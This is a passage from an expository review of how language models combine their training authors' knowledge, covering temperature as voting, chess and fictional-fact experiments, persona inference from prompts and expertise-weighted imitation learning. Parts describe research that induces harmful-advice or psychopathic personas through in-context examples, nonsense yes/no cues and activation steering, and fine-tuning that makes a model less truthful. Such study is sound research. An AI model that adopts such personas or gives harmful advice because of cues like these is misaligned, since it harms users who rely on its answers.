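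Satopää and colleagues derive how much extremizing is appropriate between these extremes. They assume N forecasters who each hold a fraction δ of the relevant information and together hold δ′. Any two of them share a proportion λ of what each holds. After converting the probabilities to points on a normal curve, the factor by which to stretch the average is centered on

N / (1 + (N − 1)λ) · √((1 − δ)/(1 − δ′)).

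The first part has the same form as the effective number of independent votes in section 2. If the forecasters share all their information, both parts equal 1 and the average needs no adjustment. The factor grows as their information overlaps less. In *Forecast combinations*, a review of 50 years of research, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) similarly conclude that combining forecasts based on heavily overlapping information is unlikely to improve accuracy. Web pages that repeat one another are like forecasters who saw the same flip.

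### Temperature as a vote

Language models have a setting, the temperature τ, that works like extremizing. It controls how strongly sampling favors the likely next tokens by raising each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With two possible answers, this is the extremizing formula with a = 1/τ. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a temperature of 0.25 turns 0.70 into 0.97. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always chooses the most probable token, which is known as greedy decoding.

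Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, analyze what this does to a model that imitates several authors. They say that a model "transcends" its authors if it scores higher than the best of them. In their setup, k authors all respond to the same inputs, each input is equally likely to go to any author, and the model has unlimited data, so it learns the authors' average distribution f̄ exactly. Let R be the average score of whoever, or whatever, is answering. Because the score is an average over possible outputs,

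R(f̄) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ).

Sampling from the model at temperature 1 amounts to picking an author at random and letting that author answer. The model's score is therefore the mean of the authors' scores, so it cannot exceed the best author's score.

This is compatible with the familiar idea that crowds are wise. Wang and colleagues recount how Francis Galton found in 1906 that the average of 787 people's estimates of an ox's weight was very close to the truth. High and low guesses canceled in the average. A text predictor trained on the same guesses would instead learn how often people wrote each number. At temperature 1, it would produce a single guess, with the same error as a typical person's.

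Lowering the temperature makes a model favor the most common answer over a random author's answer. Zhang and colleagues prove that as τ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the answer with the largest share, as in a vote among the authors, and that a sufficiently low temperature beats the best author if and only if this vote does. If ten independent authors are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a majority vote with random tie-breaking is right 90% of the time. A model that had learned their answers perfectly would therefore score 90% with greedy decoding and 70% at temperature 1. With many more such authors, greedy decoding would approach 100%.

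The vote can succeed even if every author is usually wrong. Suppose two authors each give the correct answer 40% of the time, and otherwise each repeats a different mistake. The average distribution gives the correct answer 40% and each mistake 30%, so greedy decoding is always right. Greedy decoding also works with a single careless author if the errors are random, since the correct answer is still the most frequent. Zhang and colleagues also consider specialists who are perfect on their own topic and guess at random elsewhere. On each topic, the other authors' guesses spread evenly over all the answers, so the specialist's answer has the highest average probability.

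But this vote weights authors equally or by how much they wrote, without the log-odds weights of section 2. A model that imitated the three annotators in that section, with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, would score 70% at temperature 1 and 79% with greedy decoding, both below the best annotator's 90%. The comparison with voting is also exact only for one-token answers. In longer answers, the votes for one fact may split among several phrasings.

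Greedy decoding also discards information about confidence. It gives the leading answer all the probability whether 51% or 99% of the text supports it.

### Chess models that outplay their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess, where ratings provide a measure of skill. They drew on about a billion games played on the website Lichess in 2023, and trained one model on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and a third on players up to 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. It was not given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate the models, they had each one play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three difficulty levels. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

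At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to a small number of positions. A weak player may play reasonably for most of a game and then blunder at a critical moment. If different players blunder in different ways, the good move is still the most common one. To check this, they used Stockfish to estimate the probability of winning after each possible move in 100 games by the 1000-rated model. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average probability of winning from 37.8% to 39.95%, but the gain was more than five percentage points in some positions. The model chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

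Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, moves varied most in the 1000 dataset, less in the 1300 dataset and least in the 1500 dataset. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three datasets, and the measure of diversity leaves out most of the middle of the game. Both successful models also leveled off at about 1500, which may be the best a model of this size can do without being given the board position. If so, the third model would have failed however varied its data were.

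The theory also assumes that every author responds to the same inputs, but after roughly the fifteenth move almost every chess position is unique, so there are no other players' moves in that position to count. The model must instead pool moves from positions that it represents as similar. Zhang and colleagues plotted the model's internal states and found that positions with similar chances of winning lay near each other. This makes such pooling possible, but the plot doesn't measure it.

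Pretrained language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters also answered questions about Wikipedia passages better at lower temperatures. This shows that the effect of temperature extends beyond chess, but not that the models answered better than the people who wrote their training text. Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could devise.

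### Scattered errors in a fictional world

A cleaner test needs authors whose knowledge the experimenter controls. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built such a test from a network of about 54,500 facts linking some 25,000 entities. They took the network's structure from Wikidata, an online database, but invented the names so that a pretrained model could not already have learned the facts. A typical fact is where a fictional person died.

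Abreu and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can outperform its authors. It can cancel out their errors, draw on each author's specialty, or combine facts that no single author knows.

To test the first, Abreu and colleagues gave each simulated author a copy of the network. Each fact in a copy was correct with probability c, called the coverage. Otherwise, they replaced one of its entities with another of the same type, such as one country with another. The simulated authors then wrote paragraphs about randomly chosen entities, and the researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on ten million of these paragraphs. They tested the model by having it complete sentences about the true facts.

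With 100 authors who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model completed more than 80% of the sentences correctly using greedy decoding. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the 20% of a single author. On a typical fact, about 20 authors gave the true answer and the other 80 chose wrong answers at random, so the truth was usually the most common answer even though it was far from a majority.

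Krestnikov's experiments with contradictory math solutions isolate this effect of scattering. When a single false rule produced all the wrong solutions, a model with 3.5 million parameters preferred the correct solution to the wrong one in 47% of comparisons. This rose to 79% when the wrong solutions came from two false rules chosen at random, and to 90% with ten. But the correct solution's share of the total probability was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten. Dividing the errors among more rules made each wrong solution less likely relative to the correct one, which helps greedy decoding, but it did not make the correct solution more likely at temperature 1.

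### Why shared misconceptions defeat voting

Voting fails when many authors make the same mistake, because the mistake can then win the vote. Suppose authors are right 80% of the time on ordinary questions but only 30% of the time on the one in five questions that involve a common misconception, and that their errors are independent within each kind of question. Their overall accuracy is 70%, as in the opening example. A vote among a very large number of them is almost always right on the ordinary questions and almost always wrong on the misconceptions, so its accuracy is about 80%.

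*Odds Law* (2026) states the general result. Let S stand for everything the voters have in common, and let p(S) be the probability that a voter is right given S. If the voters are otherwise independent, then as their number grows,

P(the majority is wrong) → P(p(S) < ½).

Adding voters removes only the errors that they make independently. The theorem also shows that the vote of correlated voters still converges on the truth, though more slowly, if the shared factors never make a voter more likely to be wrong than right.

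Shared misconceptions also change how confident we should be in the majority's answer. With the invented figures above, a vote of seven to three gives answer A a probability of 0.75, compared with 0.97 if authors erred independently. A vote of 70 to 30 gives A a probability of only 0.19, though independent errors would make it virtually certain. This is because ordinary questions tend to produce votes of about 80 to 20 for the truth, while misconceptions tend to produce votes of about 70 to 30 against it, so a 70–30 split among 100 authors is a sign of a misconception. An aggregator that accounted for this pattern could therefore choose the minority's answer, but neither a linear pool nor a low temperature can do so.

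Voting among language models has the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the models collectively know the answers. This probably overstates what the models know, since one of 15 may well pick the right option by luck.

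In the forum example of section 1, 43% of replies give the boiling point of water on Everest as 100 °C and 33% give the correct answer, 70 °C. Lowering the sampling temperature makes the model less accurate here. It is right a third of the time at temperature 1 and never with greedy decoding. In the textbook context, where 70 °C has 82% of the probability, greedy decoding is always right. Lowering the temperature makes the most probable answer more probable, so whether it helps depends on the weights of the authors behind each answer.

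### Authors who write about what they know

Those weights can favor the correct answer without any vote if authors write mostly about subjects they understand. A lawyer is more likely than a physicist to comment on a legal question, so text about law contains more of the lawyer's opinions. Zhang and colleagues proved that a model sampled at temperature 1 cannot beat the best author, but they assumed that all authors write about the same inputs. Abreu and colleagues drop that assumption and derive the conditions that two authors, a and b, must meet for a model to beat them both.

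Let r_a(x) and r_b(x) be the two authors' expected scores on input x, and let g(a|x) and g(b|x) be the shares of the text about x that each of them wrote, which add up to 1. These shares play the role of the author weights p(z | c) in section 1. At temperature 1, the model's score on x is g(a|x)·r_a(x) + g(b|x)·r_b(x). Subtracting r_a(x) gives the model's advantage over author a, which must be positive on average:

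E[g(b|x)·(r_b(x) − r_a(x))] > 0.

In words, b must be better than a on the inputs that b mostly writes about, by enough to make up for b's mistakes elsewhere. The same argument for author b gives

E[g(a|x)·(r_a(x) − r_b(x))] > 0.

Adding the two inequalities yields Abreu and colleagues' condition:

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0.

On average, the author who is better on an input must also write more about it.

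Suppose a physicist and a lawyer are each right 90% of the time on their own subject and 50% of the time on the other's, and a test has equal numbers of questions on both. Each scores 70%. If both write the same amount about each subject, a model that imitates them at temperature 1 also scores 70%. If 80% of the text on each subject comes from the specialist, the model scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% and beats both authors without any change in temperature. Greedy decoding would raise this to 90% if each author always gave the same answer to a given question, because the specialist's answer would then always be the most likely one.

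The combined condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the physicist is right on 90% of physics questions and 60% of legal ones, while the lawyer is right on 50% of physics questions and 65% of legal ones. If the specialist still writes 80% of the text on each subject, the condition holds. But the model scores 82% on physics and 64% on law, so it averages 73%, while the physicist averages 75%. The lawyer's small advantage on legal questions doesn't make up for the errors the lawyer adds to the physics text.

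To test this route, Abreu and colleagues divided the fictional network into 5,000 clusters of related facts and gave each author a different level of accuracy on each cluster. A parameter α controls how closely authors keep to what they know. An author who is right about a fraction s of the facts in a cluster writes down any given fact from it with probability

αs + (1 − α).

At α = 1, authors never write about a cluster on which they are always wrong. At α = 0.8, they include its facts 20% of the time, which can be enough to fill the text with errors. For example, if an author knows 1% of the network perfectly and is wrong about the rest, all of the author's sentences are true at α = 1, but only about 5% are true at α = 0.8, because the author is wrong about far more facts than they know.

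Abreu and colleagues varied α between 0.8 and 1 for authors who knew either 1% or 10% of the facts. Accuracy rose consistently with α at both levels and was nearly perfect with enough authors. This supports the idea that topic choice matters, but it is weaker evidence that topic choice overcomes shared misconceptions, which was the reason for the experiment. As far as the description shows, the authors' errors were still separate random substitutions that greedy decoding helped to remove, so the model could benefit from both voting and specialization. A stricter test would give all the nonspecialists the same wrong answer.

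Outside a simulation, authors' choice of topics can also make a model less accurate. People who write about a conspiracy theory, for example, may be less reliable on it than people in general (Section 2). The worse authors then write more of the text on that topic, and a model at temperature 1 does worse than if everyone had written equally about everything. Cues in a prompt could still shift the weight toward better authors, if the training text includes any.

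### Facts that no author knows

The third route in Abreu and colleagues' taxonomy covers questions that none of the authors could answer. One author may know who wrote the screenplay of a film, and another may know which award that screenwriter received. Neither can say which award the film's screenwriter received, but a model that learned from both has the facts it needs to answer.

Abreu and colleagues argue that a preference for simple solutions could lead a model to combine such facts. A model that memorizes two-step answers has to store an entry for each, while one that composes them has to store only the single facts and a fixed mechanism for looking up one after the other. Composition is therefore simpler once the training text contains more two-step examples than there are single facts.

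They trained a model with a billion parameters on the single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts that individual authors knew, then tested it on two-step questions that combined facts from different authors. In this experiment the authors made no mistakes. The model completed nearly all the single facts correctly but answered only 34% of the new two-step questions correctly, compared with 20% for a baseline that always guesses the most common entity of the right type. There were more two-step examples than facts in the network, so by the argument from simplicity the model should have done better, unless the fixed machinery adds a lot of complexity. Rephrasing the paragraphs in several styles raised accuracy to 37%.

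Writing out the intermediate step helped much more. When the model named the screenwriter before giving the award, its accuracy rose above 60%. Each step then relied on a fact that some author had written down, so the model again needed only to draw on the right specialist.

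## How a prompt tells the model who is writing

In the mixture equation of section 1, each author's weight depends on the context. Bayes' rule gives the correct weight:

p(z | c) = p(c | z) p(z) / Σ p(c | z′) p(z′),

where the sum runs over all possible authors z′. The prior p(z) is the author's weight before the context is known, and p(c | z) is the probability that this author would write the context. Authors gain weight when they are more likely than average to have written what came before.

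Suppose a population of 1,000 authors contains 200 informed authors, who answer 90% of questions correctly, and 800 uninformed ones, who answer 50% correctly. A model that imitates one of them at random has an expected accuracy of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 58%. Suppose also that half of the informed authors use the right technical terms, but only a tenth of the uninformed ones do. A context containing those terms could then have been written by any of 100 informed authors or 80 uninformed ones. The weight of the informed authors rises from 20% to 56%, and expected accuracy rises to 72%. The result would be the same if 5% of informed authors and 1% of uninformed ones used the terms, because only the ratio of the two shares matters.

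This cue multiplies the odds of an informed author by five. Further cues of the same strength do so again, provided they are independent among authors of each kind. The last column of the table adds an assumption, that the uninformed authors all know the answer to half of the questions and all believe the same wrong answer to the other half:

| Cues in the context | Weight of informed authors | Expected accuracy | Probability of the correct answer where the uninformed share a misconception |
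|---|---|---|---|
| One cue of ignorance | 5% | 52% | 4% |
| None | 20% | 58% | 18% |
| One cue of expertise | 56% | 72% | 50% |
| Two cues of expertise | 86% | 84% | 78% |
| Three cues of expertise | 97% | 89% | 87% |

Greedy decoding gets every question about a misconception wrong without a cue and right with two cues of expertise, although the model has learned nothing new about the questions. Real cues are seldom independent, because people who use technical terms also tend to write formally. A context with both features should therefore not multiply the odds by 25.

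Many features of a prompt could be cues to who is writing, including assertive wording (section 6) and an instruction to answer as a physicist (section 7). The question itself can also be a cue. "Are COVID vaccines safe?" could come from anyone, but "Why is the COVID vaccine so deadly?" is more typical of places where people give false answers.

Applying this calculation to language models involves three claims: that a model represents traits of the author, such as expertise; that it uses those traits when it answers; and, most demanding, that it weighs the cues as Bayes' rule prescribes. A model could represent an author's traits without using them, or use them while giving the cues too much or too little weight.

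### Inferring the traits of unknown authors

Models can infer a lot about people they have never encountered. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) had models guess personal attributes such as location, income and sex from real Reddit profiles. The models' first guess was correct up to 85% of the time, and their top three guesses included the correct answer up to 95% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. But a model that can profile an author when asked to may not do so when someone asks it about physics.

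In a more indirect task, a model predicts some of a person's answers from others. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, used 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven psychological questionnaires on subjects such as empathy, loneliness and satisfaction with life. The prompt contained one student's answers to one questionnaire, and the model answered the other six as that student. They tested 14 versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The larger ones reproduced the pattern of correlations between traits in the human data but exaggerated their strength. Even after a correction for measurement error, the correlations in models with at least 7 billion parameters were about 1.2 to 1.4 times as strong as the human ones.

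This exaggeration can occur even when a model infers the traits well. Loneliness, for example, explains only part of a person's satisfaction with life. A predictor that gives each person's most likely answer leaves out the rest, so its answers correlate more strongly with loneliness than real people's answers do.

Hsu and colleagues then looked for the traits inside the models. They trained probes, which are simple linear predictors, on a model's internal activity just before each answer. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant, 78 of 96 predictions of a student's scores on other questionnaires were statistically significant, though the average correlation was only 0.29. They also measured the direction in which internal activity moved when a trait went from low to high, and checked whether related traits had similar directions. The match with the human correlations reached 0.66 in the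 largest Qwen assistant but never exceeded 0.14 in the seven base models. Yet the probes worked about as well on the two base models they were tested on as on the matching assistants, so the base models did contain the information, in a form that the direction test missed.

Neither method shows that the models used these traits to answer. To test whether they did, Hsu and colleagues added the directions to the models' internal activity and checked how the answers changed. In one run the changes resembled the human pattern (a correlation of 0.28), but in another the resemblance was weaker and could have been due to chance. They call these interventions exploratory and do not claim that the directions produced the models' answers.

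### Predicting truthfulness from the question

In the author-mixture account, an author's most important trait is how likely they are to tell the truth. Joshi and colleagues tested whether a model infers a truthful or untruthful persona from a question. They used Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Alpaca answered each question by greedy decoding, and an automatic judge labeled the answer truthful or not. Joshi and colleagues then trained probes to predict that label from the model's internal activity while it processed the question, before it generated any of the answer.

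The best probe, at layer 17, reached an F1 score of about 65%. F1 combines the share of a classifier's detections that are correct with the share of cases it finds, and 100% is perfect. Probes did no better than chance on the instruction before each question. They improved over the course of the question and did better at its end than at any earlier point. Probing the finished answer worked only slightly better, so most of what a probe could detect was already present by the end of the question.

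A probe like this might detect how hard a question is, or how familiar its subject is to the model, rather than a persona. Joshi and colleagues checked whether the probe relied on the topic alone and found that it beat chance within five of the six largest categories, though questions within a category could still differ in difficulty. They suggest that the probe picks up the style of the question or a false assumption in it, like the one in "Why is the COVID vaccine so deadly?" A false assumption could act as a cue about the author, but it could also mislead a model that had no representation of authors.

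### Training on true answers

Joshi and colleagues also trained Alpaca further on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other 164. The questions are factually unrelated. Learning that blood type has no influence on personality, for example, does not help with a question about weather and climate. For comparison, they trained other copies on false answers to the same questions, or on the same number of ordinary questions from the datasets TriviaQA and MS MARCO. They also tested each copy on 83 questions about misconceptions from another benchmark, BIG-bench. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers:

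| Further training | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | BIG-bench, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 32 | 54 |
| True answers | 74 | 58 | 59 |
| False answers | 10 | 7 | 31 |
| TriviaQA | 24 | 15 | 45 |
| MS MARCO | 38 | 21 | 49 |

Truthfulness on TruthfulQA nearly doubled. Practice at answering questions can't explain the gain, because training on the ordinary questions brought no improvement. The model also didn't need many examples, since training on 20% of the questions worked as well as training on 80%. It even improved on whole categories, such as misconceptions, that Joshi and colleagues had left out of the training. These results fit a shift in author weights. In the invented population above, moving all the weight to the informed authors would raise accuracy from 58% to 90% without teaching the model any new facts.

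But the model may have learned a shortcut. Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer, so a model could score better just by contradicting the question more often. They included the BIG-bench questions to guard against such shortcuts. On those questions, training on true answers raised truthfulness by only five percentage points, well within the margin of error of about ten points. Training on false answers lowered it by 23 points, which is too much to be chance. Outside TruthfulQA, the evidence that training can make a model less truthful across topics is therefore stronger than the evidence that it can make one more truthful.

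### When truthful authors form a group

Joshi and colleagues built an artificial corpus of equations because nobody can rearrange who wrote what on the web to see what difference it makes. Each equation started with its author's name. Each operator had two meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers chose one at random to count as true. If they chose addition, an author might write that 3 and 2 give 5, which is true, or that they give 1, which is false. The researchers trained small four-layer models from scratch on these equations.

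In the main experiment, the text of authors A, B and C covered four operators. Four more authors, D to G, wrote about only the first three, and the models had to predict how they would use the fourth. G nearly always used the true meanings and D nearly always the false ones. In one version of the corpus, A and B were truthful about every operator and C about none. In the other, each of the three was truthful about two operators, with little overlap:

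| | Operator 1 | Operator 2 | Operator 3 | Operator 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | true | false | false |
| B | false | false | true | true |
| C | false | true | false | true |
| G | true | true | true | ? |

When A and B formed a truthful group, the models consistently predicted, over ten repetitions, that G would be truthful about the fourth operator and that D would not. In the version in the table, they predicted that G would use the false meaning. Joshi and colleagues explain that G most resembles A, who shares G's true meanings on the first two operators but uses the false meaning on the fourth. The training data included the true meaning of every operator in both versions, but the version in the table had no group of authors who were truthful about all of them.

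In the version with a truthful group, the models also seemed to work out both the true and the false answer before choosing one. Just before the model answered, a probe could recover the true result for 92% to 100% of equations and the false result for 79% to 96%, depending on the author. Control probes for the result of an unrelated operation were right for at most 48%. If large models work the same way, further training could change which answer a model gives without teaching it a new one.

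The experiment shows that small models can extend a group's habits to a new operator, but "true" in this corpus is only a label. If the researchers had swapped the labels, the models would have learned the same thing, and the group of A and B would have been the untruthful one. The experiment also gave the models each author's name, whereas a model trained on the web has to infer the author from the text. Joshi and colleagues point out that truthful authors on the web don't agree about everything.

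### Buggy prompts and buggy code

Researchers had seen context lower the quality of a model's output before they described this effect in terms of personas. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, a model that OpenAI trained on public Python code from GitHub. Codex sometimes reproduced programmers' attitudes along with their code. A version that wrote descriptions of functions produced the line "I just found this function online."

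The researchers predicted that Codex would continue confused code with more confused code, even if it could do better. To test this, they put three solved problems before a new one and measured how often Codex solved the new one correctly. The three solutions were either all correct or all contained a subtle bug, such as counting one step too many. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions, and the gap grew with model size. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. With no examples, Codex did worse than after correct solutions but better than after buggy ones. The invented population predicts this order, with no cues falling between cues of expertise and cues of ignorance.

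*Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that the larger models still wrote more correct code than the smaller ones after buggy examples. It treats the growing gap as unwanted imitation, because buggy code on the web is likely to precede more buggy code. The models might instead have done worse because the bugs were unlike anything in their training data. The Codex researchers thought this was unlikely to matter much, because GitHub is full of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of mistakes.

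Later experiments found larger effects but are harder to interpret. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) put the bug inside the function that the model had to finish. On one benchmark, the share of correct completions fell from 41–55% to 0.5–3%, depending on the model. To succeed, a model had to detect the bug and work around it, so its failure may have nothing to do with any inference about the author. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven newer models, including GPT-4, on code where programmers had made mistakes in the past, and 44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones. That looks more like memory of particular code than inference about a careless author. In the Codex test, the buggy examples were separate functions, so the model could solve the new problem without working around them.

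### Personas carried by yes and no

If models infer authors from context, they should be able to do so even from cues that mean nothing to a human reader. Feng and Radmard (2025), in *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, tested this with nonsense questions such as "Would teaspoons whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami?" They instructed a model either to behave well or to give harmful advice on one subject, such as medicine, finance or sports. After it had given some advice, they recorded how likely it was to answer "yes" or "no" to each nonsense question. They then chose the questions that best distinguished the two personas and put them, with one persona's answers, into a new conversation with no instruction about how to behave.

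In most cases, the model was more likely to give harmful advice when given the harmful persona's answers than when given random answers to the same questions. Since the questions were the same, only the pattern of yes and no answers could have conveyed the persona. This is evidence that models use an inferred persona and don't merely represent it.

The effect varied across models and conditions. In his summary, Radmard reports that it appeared for every subject in the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small. But when the model gave its yes-or-no answers with the harmful advice still in context and the original instruction removed, those answers later had the opposite effect. He suggests that the model may have adopted a defensive persona in response to advice it could not explain. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the effect varied with the subject, and answers to finance questions hardly changed.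 Feng and Radmard also had to select the most revealing questions and measure small changes in probability to see the effect. Because each model read its own answers, the experiment provides little evidence about how well models recognize human authors.

### Whether models update as Bayes' rule prescribes

Testing the Bayesian claim requires varying the amount of evidence in a prompt and measuring how far the model's behavior shifts. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) did this by filling prompts with examples of a persona's answers. It combined the examples with activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activity. The direction for a persona was the average activity on text that matched the persona minus the average on text that did not.

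Their model applies Bayes' rule in the log-odds form of section 2, adding the evidence in the context to the persona's prior log-odds. If each example supported the persona equally, this evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, N. Earlier work had found slower growth, so Bigelow and colleagues use N to the power 1 − α, where α sets how strongly later examples are discounted. They treat steering as a change to the prior. If the internal activity represents log-odds along a straight line, steering of strength m adds a fixed amount, a·m, whatever the context. Altogether,

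ln(odds of the persona) = b + a·m + γN^(1−α),

where b is the prior log-odds and γ is the strength of the evidence. For the invented population at the start of this section, b is ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 and the cue of expertise adds ln 5 = 1.61. The sum is 0.22, which corresponds to the weight of 56%.

Suppose that b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that the evidence grows with the square root of N. These invented values give the following probabilities that the model answers as the persona would:

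| Examples | No steering | Steering adds 2 to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% |
| 4 | 12% | 50% |
| 16 | 50% | 88% |
| 36 | 88% | 98% |
| 64 | 98% | 99.8% |

Each column follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the square root of N, and steering moves the curve to the left. The model reaches 50% after 16 examples without steering and after 4 with it. Without the discount (α = 0), it would reach 50% after 4 examples even without steering.

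Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with five personas that the model would rarely adopt unprompted: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic and two kinds of moral nihilist. For each persona, they showed the model 1,000 statements and asked it to answer yes or no to whether it would say them. The prompts contained up to 128 examples, all in character. After fitting the four constants to the model's average answers, they predicted its behavior at steering strengths left out of the fit. The predicted probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, and the correlation was 0.97 for the number of examples at which the persona took over.

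The formula worked about as well for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with correlations for the probabilities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.98. The Llama model adopted the personas after only a few examples. The formula also predicted how quickly a model learned to give the wrong labels to financial news (0.96), a task that involves no persona. It fit less well for traits that models show readily, such as an interest in science (0.87). Under strong steering, the pattern no longer held and the answers moved toward chance. Steering had no clear effect on phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft.

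These predictions are impressive, but they support the Bayesian claim less than the correlations suggest. The formula has four constants fitted to the data, and many processes that accumulate evidence gradually would produce an S-shaped curve. Calling steering a change of prior is also partly a choice of words, because a fixed addition to the log-odds could equally be a fixed piece of evidence. The persona experiments never gave a model conflicting examples, for which Bayes' rule makes more distinctive predictions. The formula also describes averages over 100 random prompts, so responses to individual prompts may follow the curve less closely.

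The discount is harder to judge, because one person's answers are not independent evidence for the persona. Someone may endorse several cynical statements because of a single grudge, and a correct calculation would then give each additional answer less weight, as it does for the correlated annotators in section 2. If the answers were independent, Bayes' rule would give the hundredth as much weight as the first, and the models would be underreacting. To tell whether the models discount by the right amount, one would need to know how often such answers occur together in the training text.

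The same is true of the prior. Bigelow and colleagues estimate b from a model's behavior, not from how often such people appear in its training data. Their models had also gone through post-training, which, according to the AI company Anthropic's persona selection model, refines one of the many characters a pretrained model can simulate (section 9). A stricter test would train models on text by authors whose numbers and reliability the researchers control, then check whether each cue changes the models' answers by the amount Bayes' rule requires.

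## Whether training teaches a model which sources to trust

The experiments in section 4 mostly concern how models use cues about an author after training. A separate question is whether training itself gives more weight to reliable sources, as the crowd-labeling methods of section 2 do. Some imitation-learning programs are designed to do this. In imitation learning, a program learns a skill, such as driving or chess, by copying demonstrations.

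### Estimating the skill of demonstrators

The simplest kind of imitation learning, behavioral cloning, treats all demonstrations as equally good. Like pretraining, it reproduces the average behavior of the people who supplied the data, including their mistakes. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, developed a method called ILEED that also uses the identity of each demonstrator. They adapted it from models of annotators in the tradition of Dawid and Skene. In ILEED, demonstrator i in situation x chooses action a with probability

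ρᵢ(x) · π*(a | x) + (1 − ρᵢ(x)) / K,

where π* is the best policy, K is the number of possible actions, and ρᵢ(x) is the demonstrator's expertise. Someone with an expertise of 1 always follows the best policy, and someone with an expertise of 0 acts at random. If there are two actions and one of them is always right, a demonstrator is right with probability (1 + ρ)/2. The three annotators of section 2, with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, would therefore have expertise levels of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2.

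Training estimates the policy π* and the demonstrators' expertise levels together, by maximizing the probability of the recorded actions. The program then follows only π*, so it doesn't reproduce the demonstrators' mistakes, but a language model has no such final step.

The data do not always determine both the policy and the expertise. If people choose A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time, they may be experts whose policy mixes the two actions, or they may have an expertise of 0.5 and a best policy of always choosing A. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the method can recover the right policy if it is given the skills each situation requires and the situations overlap enough in those skills.

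In one simulation, ten demonstrators moved through a room with obstacles. One was competent, and the other nine acted almost at random. ILEED earned an average reward of 0.91 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.18 for behavioral cloning. Poor demonstrations explain only part of this gap, since cloning scored 0.63 even when all ten demonstrators were competent. In another test, each of three demonstrators had mastered one of three tasks and acted almost at random on the other two. ILEED scored 0.70, higher than the best demonstrator's 0.44, so it had combined their specialties.

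Beliaev and colleagues also divided chess players into five groups by rating and gave ILEED their endgame moves without the ratings. ILEED's estimate of expertise rose with each group, from 0.9207 for the weakest to 0.9329 for the strongest, although the top two groups were almost tied.

ILEED assumes that mistakes are random, so if most demonstrators made the same mistake, it could treat that mistake as the best policy. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) allow for shared mistakes in *Imitating the Imperfect*. They assume that all demonstrators mix the same good policy with the same flawed one, in different proportions, and they train a classifier to predict which demonstrator performed each action. Suppose one demonstrator follows the good policy 90% of the time, another follows it 10% of the time, and both supply equal amounts of data. An action that only the good policy would produce then comes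 from the better demonstrator 90% of the time, so the classifier's predictions carry information about quality. The method alternates between scoring the actions and re-estimating each demonstrator's share of good ones, much as Dawid and Skene alternate between estimating labels and error rates.

Pan and colleagues simulated six demonstrators who controlled virtual robots. When the true shares ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the estimates were off by less than 0.004. When the shares all lay between 0.05 and 0.15, the estimates were off by 0.03 to 0.13, often as much as the shares. Demonstrators with similar skill produce similar data, so knowing who acted helps little in judging whether the action was good.

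The method also doesn't identify which of the two policies is the good one. A solution with every share reversed fits the data equally well, as in section 2, so an expert has to check at least one action. In the low-skill test, assuming that people are usually right would have led to choosing the flawed policy. The simulated demonstrators were exact mixtures of two policies, as the method assumes, and real people may be harder to separate.

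### Why text prediction might still favor reliable sources

Both methods use data that identifies who supplied each demonstration, but pretraining usually mixes documents from every source without labels. *The SMeL Test* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for media literacy, argues that models must therefore tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style.

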